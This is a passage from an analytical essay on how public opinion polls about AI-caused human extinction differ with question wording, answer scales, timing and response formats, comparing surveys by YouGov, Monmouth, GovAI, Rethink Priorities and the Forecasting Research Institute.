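Hubinger's estimate was one of several warnings in the second week of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and both Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Public First began interviewing for Politico within days of these events, on 13 September. Yahoo/YouGov and The Argument had finished polling months earlier, so differences between their shares and the September ones could reflect these events as well as the new wording.

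Poll answers differ widely even when the news background is roughly the same. The two likelihood questions had already produced shares 26 points apart before the warnings, so September's events can't have caused that gap. After the warnings, Public First and Quinnipiac published shares 10 points apart within about two weeks of each other. Opinion may have moved a little in that time, but a much simpler explanation is that one pollster asked people to rate the risk and the other asked about concern.

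There is good evidence that the warnings moved opinion somewhat. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* connects growing worry in Britain with that week's warnings. YouGov has also kept the same wording when asking Americans about the end of the human race, which makes the answers easier to compare over time. The rise in concern since 2023 is among liberals, while conservatives went from 45% to 44%. But there were three years of other AI news between the two polls, so the rise can't be credited to the September warnings alone.

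Quinnipiac's results point to a smaller effect. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported 55% in March, up 11 points since April 2025. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% the previous April. Opinion on these everyday questions was therefore growing more negative well before the warnings, and it hardly changed afterwards on the one Quinnipiac repeated in September. These results don't settle whether the warnings changed opinion about extinction, since a warning that AI may kill everyone gives people little reason to change their minds about how it will affect their daily lives or jobs.

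In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, but 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make their products look powerful. The warnings were unlikely to raise the second group's estimate of the risk and may have lowered it.

The warnings may also have changed which period people had in mind. Before September, people answering an undated question had little reason to think of a particular period. After Hubinger's post, some respondents had just heard about a danger within ten years, and may have answered Politico's undated question as if it were about the next decade. If so, even repeating the question word for word would not fully separate new fears from a new interpretation of the question.

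The timing of the polls also biases the results. Public First, YouGov and Quinnipiac all asked about the end of humanity in the same month, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Pollsters ask about a danger when it is in the news, which is also when people are most likely to be alarmed by it. They ask less often in quiet months, so a chart of all the published results could show a steeper rise in alarm than really happened.

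## Does "catastrophe" draw more agreement than "extinction"?

Polls about AI cover harms ranging from injuries to a few people to the death of everyone. Some milder outcomes have drawn less agreement than graver ones. A milder outcome is easier to believe, so it should draw more agreement if the rest of the question stays the same, but in published polls the rest of the question usually changes too.

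### Which outcomes include others

| Named outcome | The least that would make it true |
|---|---|
| Harm to people | AI injures a few people |
| A very bad outcome for humanity | Life becomes much worse, even if nobody dies |
| A catastrophe | A large disaster, usually of unstated size |
| A threat to humanity | A serious danger, even if humanity escapes it |
| Extinction | No humans remain |

If AI kills everyone, it has harmed people, and almost anyone would call the result very bad and a catastrophe. So harm, a very bad result and catastrophe all include extinction, at least in the ordinary sense of the words, and the ordering rule applies to them.

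A catastrophe and a threat to human existence are harder to rank by probability. A disaster that kills ten million people is a catastrophe, but it doesn't threaten the existence of a species of eight billion. A threat to human existence may also pass without a catastrophe, as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did. Neither outcome includes the other, so a consistent person can think either one more probable.

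"A risk to humanity" is vague, because one respondent may take it to mean extinction while another thinks of mass unemployment. The published share adds their answers together, and nobody can separate them afterwards. A broad outcome isn't necessarily vague, since everybody knows what would count as "harm to at least one person".

The cause named in a question matters as well as the harm. In September 2026, CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Harm to people is the mildest outcome in the table, but "on their own" excludes any harm people might do with AI. Someone who expects terrorists to end humanity with an AI-designed virus expects extinction because of AI, but can still deny that AI will hurt anyone on its own. This view is plausible, since the Quinnipiac University Poll found more worry about people using AI to do harm than about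 AI acting alone.

### 86% for a catastrophe, 76% for a threat to existence

The best-known comparison comes from an online poll of 1,001 American voters that YouGov conducted for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in July 2023. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 86% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event and 76% believed it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Since the same people answered both questions, the 10-point gap looks like the effect of naming a milder outcome.

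However, the two questions asked for different judgements. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls and their answer categories from the research group AI Impacts, shows that voters were asked how likely the catastrophic event was, but how concerned they were about the threat to existence. The gap could therefore come from the named outcome, from the difference between likelihood and concern, or from both.

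The answer scale was also unusual. Its four answers were "extremely", "very", "somewhat" and "not at all", so three of the four counted as agreement. The Monmouth University Poll (2023), whose scale had two answers on each side, gives a good idea of how much this matters. In January 2023, Monmouth asked 805 American adults by telephone how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race".

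| Answer | Catastrophic event, how likely (institute) | Threat to existence, how concerned (institute) | Threat to existence, how worried (Monmouth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely | 28% | 24% | Not an option |
| Very | 25% | 19% | 25% |
| Somewhat | 33% | 33% | 30% |
| Not too | Not an option | Not an option | 28% |
| Not at all | 7% | 18% | 16% |
| Headline share | 86% | 76% | 55% |

Monmouth's headline share is 21 points below the institute's for what seems to be the same outcome, yet almost the same proportion rejected the idea outright, 16% in one poll and 18% in the other. The most likely explanation is that slightly worried people told Monmouth they were "not too worried", while in the institute's poll they had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all", and mostly chose "somewhat". The polls also differed in other ways, since the institute surveyed voters online, six months later,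 after a wave of news about AI risk. But the lack of a "not too" option in the institute's poll may well have changed the headline share more than the switch from "threat to existence" to "catastrophic event" did.

The gap between the institute's two questions remains among the strongest answers. 53% of voters called the catastrophe "extremely" or "very" likely, and 43% were "extremely" or "very" concerned about the threat to existence. At least 10% of voters must also have called the catastrophe likely without being concerned about the threat. Those answers are consistent, because these voters may have been thinking of a disaster with many survivors.

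The institute had a reason to want high numbers. Its release describes a mission to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and AI Impacts labels the institute a pro-caution advocacy organisation. The institute chose what to ask and which totals to lead with, though that doesn't make the answers false. The release is also inconsistent about the catastrophic event, giving 83% in its opening and 86% later. The 86% figure matches the answer categories.

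Newspapers then changed the results a little more. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* correctly described the 76% as worried, whereas the release had said they "believe". But it reported that 7% thought a catastrophic event unlikely, when those voters had called it "not at all likely". The poll didn't offer a "not very likely" option, so we can't tell how many voters thought it merely unlikely.

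### When the graver outcome draws more agreement

Another pair of questions gives the opposite result. In May 2023, Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 4,415 Americans online. According to AI Impacts, 61% believed that AI's uncontrollable effects could be harmful enough to risk humankind's future, while 52% said AI was bad for humanity. So at least 9% saw a possible risk to humankind's future but did not call AI bad for humanity.

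People can consistently agree with the graver statement and reject the milder one, because "could" refers only to a possibility, whereas calling AI bad for humanity is an overall judgment. For example, someone might expect AI to cure diseases but see a small chance of disaster. To measure the effect of the outcome alone, a pollster would have to use "could" in both statements or in neither.

Press coverage also reworded the Reuters/Ipsos result. Daily Maverick (2023) described the 61% as people who believe AI "poses risks to humanity", and elsewhere as people who foresee "adverse outcomes". Another 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Almost any technology has adverse outcomes, so a reader who saw only that phrase might be surprised that 22% disagreed.

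AI Impacts lists a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 50% of 2,200 respondents agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat, but only 37% called AI unsafe. So at least 13% agreed with the statement without calling AI unsafe. Some may have meant that AI was safe in 2017 but would become dangerous later. Others may have agreed with a dramatic statement simply because the pollster put it to them.

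Different answer formats can also reverse the expected order between polls. In July 2023, the same month as the AI Policy Institute's poll, a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered voters found that 74% thought AI can be dangerous. That is a much weaker claim than "AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event", but it drew 12 points less agreement. The other 26% chose the alternative answer, that the fears are overblown. Respondents with mild doubts could comfortably choose that answer, while those in the institute's poll could disagree only by choosing "not at all likely".

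In Public First's British poll of March 2023, a breakdown in civilisation drew no more agreement than extinction, but the question about breakdown covered a shorter period and had different answer options, which may have lowered agreement. Public First also partly mixed the two outcomes in its American poll. It asked people who had put the chance of extinction below 1% for their reasons, and 53% chose an answer saying that other dangers were more likely to destroy human civilisation.

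*Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a more recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, from September 2026, in which 73% of 1,277 adults worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Eight days later, Quinnipiac published the same percentage for concern about a threat to human survival, which is far graver. The Reuters/Ipsos question was partly about companies, so the match doesn't show that Americans ignore the difference between the two outcomes. Someone could think serious harm unlikely and still want companies to do more to prevent it, or think it certain and believe that companies have done all they can. The article's headline replaced "serious harm" with "disaster".

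### How the gap between outcomes changed

Monmouth asked its question about human existence in April 2015 and again, with the same wording, in January 2023. Both times it also asked whether AI would do society more harm than good, so the results show whether answers about the milder and the graver outcome changed together.

| Monmouth's result | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
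| AI would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| AI would hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% |
| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | 44% | 55% |

Between 2015 and 2023, the share of people worried that AI could threaten human existence rose by 11 points, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good hardly changed. Chance would not easily produce a rise that large, even with the 2023 poll's large margin of error of 5.7 points. The two shares were about equal in 2015, but by 2023 the share worried about human existence was 14 points higher.

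The gap between poll answers about a "threat to existence" and about "harm" may therefore change over time. News about AI can make people think more about one outcome without changing their view of the other. A 2015 comparison of the two wordings would have been a poor guide to the same comparison in 2023.

Age differences also suggest that these phrases aren't just weaker and stronger versions of one another. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried about a threat to human existence, against 46% of those aged 18 to 34. But in a YouGov poll less than three months later, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending the human race, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. Perhaps older people see AI as a threat but don't expect it to end the human race. It is at least as plausible that the two polls reached different kinds of people, since Monmouth telephoned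 a random sample and YouGov used volunteers from an online panel. Monmouth's age groups were also small, so its 15-point gap is uncertain.

### "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction"

Some surveys put two outcomes into a single answer. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based at the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Respondents read a definition of high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. They had to suppose that such machines could exist one day and say what overall impact they expected the machines to have on humanity in the long run. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* gives the results.

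| Expected impact | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| Don't know | 18% |

The 12% includes people who expect extinction and people who expect something terrible that humanity survives, such as a permanent dictatorship. The word "possibly" in the answer means it also fits respondents who couldn't decide between the two. The poll doesn't show how many people are in each group, so quoting the 12% as the share of Americans who expect extinction assumes that everyone who chose this answer had extinction in mind.

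The example may also have changed how people used the scale. Someone who expected AI to ruin society, but not to cause extinction, might have chosen "extremely bad" if it had no example, but "on balance bad" when the example was "human extinction". The top of the scale had no matching example, such as an end to all disease. If mentioning extinction deterred people from choosing the bottom answer, the 12% is too low even as an estimate of how many expected an extremely bad outcome.

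The answer also doesn't show how many people took extinction seriously as a possibility, because it records only a best guess or an average of some kind. Suppose someone gives machine intelligence a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of making life much better. Asked what overall impact they expect, they may well choose "on balance good", and the results won't show the 20%. Another person might give extinction a 60% chance and choose the bottom answer.

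GovAI could have separated the groups by offering "extremely bad, but humanity survives" and "human extinction" as different answers. Even then, far fewer respondents would choose extinction as the expected result than would give it at least a 10% chance.

### Harm to a tenth of humanity

The same survey also asked about a much more precisely described outcome. GovAI defined a global risk for respondents as an uncertain event that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population (more than 700 million people at the time). It then showed each person five of fifteen such risks. One of the fifteen was harmful consequences of AI, described as widespread harm to humans, the economy and the environment. The survey had 573 people estimate how likely this was within the next ten years.

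| Chance of harmful consequences of AI within ten years | Share |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 28% |
| 20% to 40% | 16% |
| 40% to 60% | 19% |
| 60% to 80% | 12% |
| Above 80% | 16% |
| Don't know | 9% |

About 28% of respondents put the chance at 60% or more. In Rethink Priorities' poll five years later, only 9% of adults called extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. Both questions covered a decade. AI had become far more capable and far better known by 2023, which should have raised the later figure. A 60% chance also sounds like a stricter test than "moderately likely". This is fairly good evidence that the named outcome made a large difference, though it comes from two surveys with different scales.

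The answer scale probably raised GovAI's figures. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* notes that the average answers imply that about eight of the fifteen risks would happen within ten years. It suggests that respondents may have clustered around the middle option, 40% to 60%, and warns against taking the percentages literally.

Putting a number in a definition doesn't guarantee that people use the definition, either. GovAI also asked how large the impact would be for several countries or industries if the AI risk came true. Half of respondents said moderate, minor or minimal, and only 15% said catastrophic. Many of them were clearly not imagining a disaster on the scale of a world war. They had some reason not to, because a "significant negative impact" on a tenth of humanity need not kill anyone. A deep recession would qualify, and a global recession was one of the other fourteen risks.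 If GovAI had written "kills at least 10% of the world's population", the answers might have been much lower.

GovAI tried to connect the ten-year answers with those about machine intelligence. Counting each range at its midpoint, the average chance of harmful consequences was about 44%. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of existing within ten years. If harm on a global scale can come only from machines that capable, then:

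P(global harm, if the machines exist) = 44% ÷ 54% ≈ 80%

That is hard to reconcile with the long-run question, where only 34% expected the machines to be bad on balance or extremely bad. A respondent could expect both widespread harm and a good overall result, but it seems unlikely that so many did. More likely, the assumption is wrong, and respondents were also thinking of harm from ordinary AI, such as cyberattacks or lost jobs. If so, the ten-year figure is weak evidence of how many people feared a disaster close to extinction.

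### Four phrases for the end of humanity

Pollsters and journalists use "human extinction", "the end of the human race", "destroy humanity" and "end all human life" interchangeably. In April 2023, YouGov asked about "the end of the human race on Earth" and also described this in its article as extinction, the end of humanity and wiping out humanity. Politico's pollster asked about destroying humanity, and Landymore wrote about wiping everyone out.

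The phrases overlap heavily, but a careful respondent could tell them apart. "On Earth" leaves room for survivors on Mars. A species can also go extinct because its members stop having children, and YouGov's list of possible causes of extinction included a global inability to have children. "End all human life" describes that slow decline less well because it suggests killing. "Humanity" can also mean the qualities that make people human, so a respondent who thinks AI will leave people lonely and without purpose might say it will destroy humanity, yet have no opinion about extinction. That view of AI is fairly common. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 60% said, after reading brief arguments, that AI would undermine meaning in our lives.

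Three American polls used different phrases in undated likelihood questions, which at least keeps the judgement the same.

| Phrase | Poll | Headline share |
|---|---|---|
| AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth" | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
| "AI will destroy humanity" | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| Humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |

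"Destroy humanity" has the highest share, as we would expect from the loosest phrase. The 17-point gap between "end of the human race" and "go extinct" is hard to explain by meaning, since the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. YouGov's 2023 respondents had just considered the end of humanity over four periods and were rating AI alongside eight other causes, which could easily have affected their answers more than the wording did.

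None of these pollsters reports a split-sample experiment on the four phrases. One survey of AI researchers randomly assigned different extinction wordings, but researchers may read such phrases more closely than the public does. A proper test might not find large differences. GovAI's 2018 survey randomly assigned people to be asked whether AI, robots, or both together require careful management. Between 82% and 84% of each group agreed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

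Answers can also vary widely when the named outcome is the same. Public First's American respondents gave a median chance of 1% that AI would cause extinction within a century. Rethink Priorities asked Americans in June 2023 about extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. The periods differ by only about 23 years, which can't plausibly explain a fifteenfold gap. Public First offered six answer options, with 1% the third lowest, and people often take the middle of a scale as a hint about what is normal.

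AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that the public's real estimate must be much lower than 15%, because people see several other dangers as bigger than AI. That is probably right, but the ranking alone doesn't prove it. A person could give extinction by 2100 a 20% chance from nuclear war, 18% from climate change, 16% from a pandemic and 15% from AI. AI would rank last, and the total would be 69%, which is extremely gloomy but possible. To rule out the 15%, a pollster would need to ask the same people for the chance of extinction from any cause and check whether their answers for the separate causes add up to no more than that.

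## Is worrying about extinction the same as expecting it?

Journalists often report people's worry that AI will end humanity as if it were a forecast. YouGov has asked Americans the same question about this worry for three years, and in one poll it also asked how likely they thought the outcome was. Its results can show how worry has changed and how closely it matches expectation.

### Three years of one question

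Americans were about as concerned in spring 2026 that AI could end the human race as they were in April 2023, though concern dipped in between. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November (YouGov, 2023), then 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). By spring 2026 it was 45%. Comparing only two of these polls can suggest a misleading trend, since the share fell 9 points from April 2023 to March 2025 and rose 8 points from then to spring 2026.

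The wording stayed the same, so it can't explain the changes, but chance can explain some of them. The June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so the 6-point rise only just exceeds it. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June. A single sample with too many pessimists could raise both figures in June, but it couldn't produce a rise over four polls, so some of the rise in concern was probably real.

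The rest of the questionnaire changed even though the question's wording stayed the same. In the first poll of April 2023, only two questions came before this one. In spring 2026, YouGov asked more than twenty questions first, mostly about AI, including whether respondents or anyone they knew had lost work because of it. Changing the earlier questions made no visible difference to the headline share in April 2023, so the effect may be small, but nobody has tested it with so many earlier questions.

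More people have also become unsure. About 11% apparently gave no opinion in November 2023, compared with 18% in spring 2026. Between the two polls, the concerned share rose by only 2 points among all respondents, but by about 7 points among those who gave an opinion.

Between 2023 and 2026, YouGov found that concern rose 19 points among liberals and almost not at all among conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their rise adds only about 5 points to the national share, which is easy to miss in polls of 1,100 people. YouGov also found a party gap when it asked about "a technology", rather than AI, ending the human race: 46% of Democrats were worried, compared with 37% of Republicans.

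Liberals may have come to think extinction is more likely. They may also have grown more hostile to AI companies and used the question to express that hostility, or different people may now call themselves liberal. A question about concern can't separate these explanations because it doesn't measure what respondents expect to happen.

### Nine ways for humanity to end

The second YouGov poll of April 2023 covered nine possible causes of human extinction, which allows a rough test of whether concern reflects how bad people think extinction would be or how likely they think it is. The outcome is the same whatever the cause, so if respondents were reporting only how bad it would be, all nine causes should have drawn about the same concern. If they were reporting only how likely it was, the causes should have come in the same order for concern as for likelihood.

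YouGov's article gives both figures for six of the nine.

| Cause of the end of humanity | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| An act of God | 42% | 62% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

The first explanation clearly fails, since concern ranged from 25% to 66%. Probability explains the answers much better. The same two causes were at the top of both lists and the same two at the bottom, and the two shares were within 5 points of each other for every cause in the table except an act of God.

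At least 20% of respondents thought an act of God was likely to end humanity but were not concerned about it. Some believers may see such an end as good, or think it pointless to worry about God's decisions. Similarly, only 37% were concerned about asteroids, but asteroids ranked above AI for likelihood, so at least 44% must have thought them likely to wipe out humanity. AI, by contrast, ranked higher for concern (fifth) than for likelihood (seventh). Perhaps people worry more about a danger that other people are creating and could stop.

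The poll's design made the two columns look more alike than they otherwise would. YouGov asked respondents about their concern over a cause only if they had not called it impossible. The 10% who thought AI could not possibly end humanity therefore counted as unconcerned, although some might have said they were concerned anyway. About 51% of those who got the concern question about AI were concerned.

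The similar totals for AI also don't prove that the same people gave both answers. The 46% and the 44% add up to only 90%, so in theory the two groups need not overlap. That is very unlikely, but only a table of each person's two answers would show how many people worried about AI extinction without expecting it.

A tenth of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including alien invasion, and they account for 10 percentage points of the 46% who were concerned about AI. But a general tendency to worry doesn't explain why 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI, compared with 37% of those who never used them, because the two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%). Frequent users are probably younger, and younger people worried more about AI, so using the tools may not be what made them concerned.

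People can also expect a considerable risk without worrying about it much. In a June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 68% of US adults worried "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Half of adults put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 15% or more, so at least 18% must have given an estimate that high while worrying little. Similarly, Jain (2026) found that most voters who thought AI extinction likely did not rank AI among their top issues.

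### What an average of 26% means

Asking for a percentage avoids the ambiguity of "concerned" and "somewhat likely", but the result still depends on how the pollster summarises the answers. Rethink Priorities estimated that US adults would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 26% on average, with a median of 15% and a most common answer of about 1%. An estimated 13% would answer exactly zero.

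All of these can be true at once if, for example, ten people answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 10%, 20%, 27%, 50%, 60% and 90%.

The average is 26% because the answers add up to 260, and the three highest account for 200 of that. If the person who answered 90% had answered 30%, the average would fall to 20% but the median would stay the same. The median is 15%, halfway between the two middle answers, 10% and 20%. Half of the group answered below the median, but nobody answered 15% itself. Only three people gave the most common answer, 1%.

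A newspaper could therefore truthfully report either that Americans see a one-in-four chance of extinction from AI or that their most common answer is one in a hundred. The first report would mislead readers who took it to mean that a typical American gives that answer, or that a quarter of Americans expect extinction. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution of answers.

These percentages also help interpret the verbal answers. In YouGov's poll two months earlier, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity. If YouGov's respondents held the same beliefs as Rethink Priorities', the estimates of the most pessimistic 44% would start slightly above the median, so "somewhat likely" would begin not far above 15%, well below an even chance. The comparison is rough because YouGov's question didn't specify a date.

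The 15% may also seem to contradict Rethink Priorities' own April poll, in which an estimated 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely", probably in answer to the question about the next ten years. But at a constant risk, a 15% chance by 2100 means only about 2% in the first decade:

1 − 0.85^(10/77) ≈ 2.1%

Many people would call a 2% chance "not at all likely", so someone could give both answers and be consistent.

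### When 50% means "I don't know"

Some of the high percentages may not be estimates. In surveys that asked for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, psychologists noticed that too many people answered exactly 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, report two studies of this excess, which appeared when people could write any number and vanished when they chose from a list of explicit options. Their explanation is that some people write 50 because they are thinking "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, examined how analysts could redistribute the excess 50s among other numbers.

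More direct evidence comes from asking people what they meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Estimates from people who didn't know were also less closely related to their age and illnesses, so they were worse guides to actual risk. People with less education and weaker number skills were more likely to answer 50%, and this was because they were more likely not to know the answer.

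Almost everyone knows more about their own health than about AI extinction, so probably at least as many people answer 50% out of ignorance when the question is about AI. If the person who answered 50% in the invented group of ten meant "I don't know", leaving that answer out lowers the average from 26% to 23% and the median from 15% to 10%. The effect on Rethink Priorities' figures could be larger or smaller, depending on how many people wrote 50 and why.

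An answer near 50% can also be sincere. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience taken before a Harvard University event on AI risk. The median answer for the chance of AI causing extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment of humanity was in the 40–60% band. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend, so many of them may well have believed the odds were roughly even. But the survey did not distinguish them from people who picked the middle band because they were unsure.

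A pollster could deal with much of this by adding a "don't know" option or by asking, as Bruine de Bruin and Carman did, whether the number was a real estimate.

### One in thirty million

The Forecasting Research Institute found that how a question is asked can change the answer far more than a few extra answers of 50% could. In its survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

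In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the institute first showed respondents ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

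Since 2% is 1 in 50, the second answer for AI is 600,000 times lower than the first. Opinion could not plausibly have changed that much between the two surveys.

| Survey | How people answered | Median chance of extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US | Percentage, by 2100 | 15% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Percentage, by 2100 | 2% |
| Public First, US | One of six options, within a century | 1% |
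| Forecasting Research Institute, follow-up | "1 in X" after ten examples, by 2100 | 0.0000033% |

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The examples probably mattered a great deal. Someone who wants to say "extremely unlikely" and has just seen lightning listed at 1 in 300,000 may feel that 1 in 1,000 is much too high. If the rarest example had been a fatal car accident, the same person might have stopped at 1 in 10,000.

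Percentages push answers the other way. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000 has to write 0.001%, and many people will round that to 0% or to 1%, which is a thousand times too high. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using frequencies for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It also notes that people generally see "5%" as a smaller risk than "1 in 20". They may therefore give a higher probability when answering in percent to express the same alarm, though this could account for only a tiny part of a 600,000-fold gap.

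The "1 in X" format can also confuse people, because a larger X means a smaller risk. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) describes research in which almost 30% of German and American participants could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk. Some of the institute's respondents may have written a very large number when they meant a very large risk. They were all college graduates, so this mistake was probably less common among them than among the general public.

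Taken literally, the lower answer is hard to believe. It would make extinction from AI by 2100 a third as probable as a random newborn becoming president. But accepting 2% because it looks more reasonable would be just as hasty. People who have never tried to estimate a risk may have no number in mind until a pollster asks for one. The institute says in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Asking the question may therefore raise the estimate the pollster wants to measure.

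Even the two surveys that asked for percentages got different medians, 15% and 2%, for the same outcome and deadline. Education may explain part of the gap, since the lower figure comes only from graduates and less educated people answer "50%" more often. Rethink Priorities also showed its respondents a statement by AI experts and others that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which may have raised their estimates if they read it before answering.

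### Naming the likely causes

Pollsters can ask people what is most likely to cause human extinction, without asking how worried they are or what percentage chance they would give it. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down, with no list to choose from, the three things they thought most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the replies into categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics.

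More people choose AI when a poll includes it in a list of options. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 16% of Americans picked it, which placed it fifth, behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. That poll covered another country a year later and set no time limit, but a 2023 YouGov poll of Britain, which is a closer comparison, had a similar result, with about 17% picking AI from a list.

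The list probably caused the difference in Britain. Climate change fell from 58% unprompted to 38% with a list, partly because people picked fewer causes from the list than they wrote down themselves, yet AI still rose. Rethink Priorities suggests that many people don't think of AI until someone mentions it, or that they do think of it but are afraid of looking silly. If they hadn't thought of it, the list creates some of the agreement. If they were afraid of looking silly, it reveals agreement that was already there.

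Both formats only rank dangers, so what people think of other dangers affects whether they name AI. In the American poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, the reverse of the order in YouGov's 2026 question about "a technology". The 6-point gap could partly be chance, but 56% of Democrats also used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so a Republican with the same view of AI as a Democrat was more likely to have a choice left for it. Rethink Priorities offers a similar explanation for Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to name AI most often and climate change less often than voters for left-wing parties.

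## Can a nearer date draw more agreement than a later date or none?

More people might call human extinction likely "within 10 years" than call it likely when the question gives no date. This would break the ordering rule, but it could happen because people asked about the next ten years may think of dangers that people asked about the whole future don't. No published poll of the public clearly shows such a reversal. It also seems that no pollster has run the split-sample experiment that could show one, in which some people are given a near date and others a later date or none.

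Higher agreement for the nearer date counts as a reversal only if both questions ask about likelihood and have matching samples, named outcomes and answer options. Even then, people may call a smaller chance "likely" when the period is short, so answers given as percentages would be better evidence than answers given in words.

### Public polls that seem to show a reversal

The best candidates are polls about extinction from any cause. Shortly after the climate protests of September 2019, The Washington Times (2019) reported a HarrisX poll in which 29% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that, within the next 10 to 15 years, the earth would become uninhabitable and humanity would be wiped out. In 2013, Randle and Eckersley had asked 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia about the next 100 years. University of Wollongong's *The far future is rapidly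 drawing closer* reports that 24% of them put the risk of humans being wiped out at 50% or more. When YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults how many years it would take for humans to die out, only 3% chose less than 100.

| Poll | Period | What counted as agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarrisX, 2019 | 10–15 years | At least "somewhat likely" | 29% |
| Randle and Eckersley, 2013 | 100 years | A risk of 50% or more | 24% |
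| YouGov Britain, 2022 | Less than 100 years | A best guess that humans will die out by then | 3% |

Agreement seems to fall as the period gets longer, but the polls differ too much for this to be a true reversal. HarrisX's voters only had to call the outcome somewhat likely, and many people would describe a 30% chance that way. In Randle and Eckersley's survey, 39% gave a risk of at least 30%, so with that cut-off the hundred-year share is higher than HarrisX's. YouGov's respondents had to say when humans would die out. Someone who sees a 40% chance of extinction this century should still choose a later period or say that humans will survive, so the 3% leaves out most people who think the risk is serious but below even odds.

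HarrisX's 29% is also slightly above the 27% of voters who, according to Jain, said in 2026 that extinction because of AI was likely, in answer to a question that gave no date. HarrisX asked about extinction from any cause, which can be more probable within 15 years than extinction from AI is at any time. The comparison therefore wouldn't break the ordering rule even if the polls had matched in every other way.

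Polls can get very different answers to the same question. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg ran several studies on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Two of them, each with more than 200 people, asked the same question about extinction in the next 50 years. The median answer was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other, which is 100,000 times lower. If Greenberg had changed the date between the two studies, the difference would have looked like a large effect of the date.

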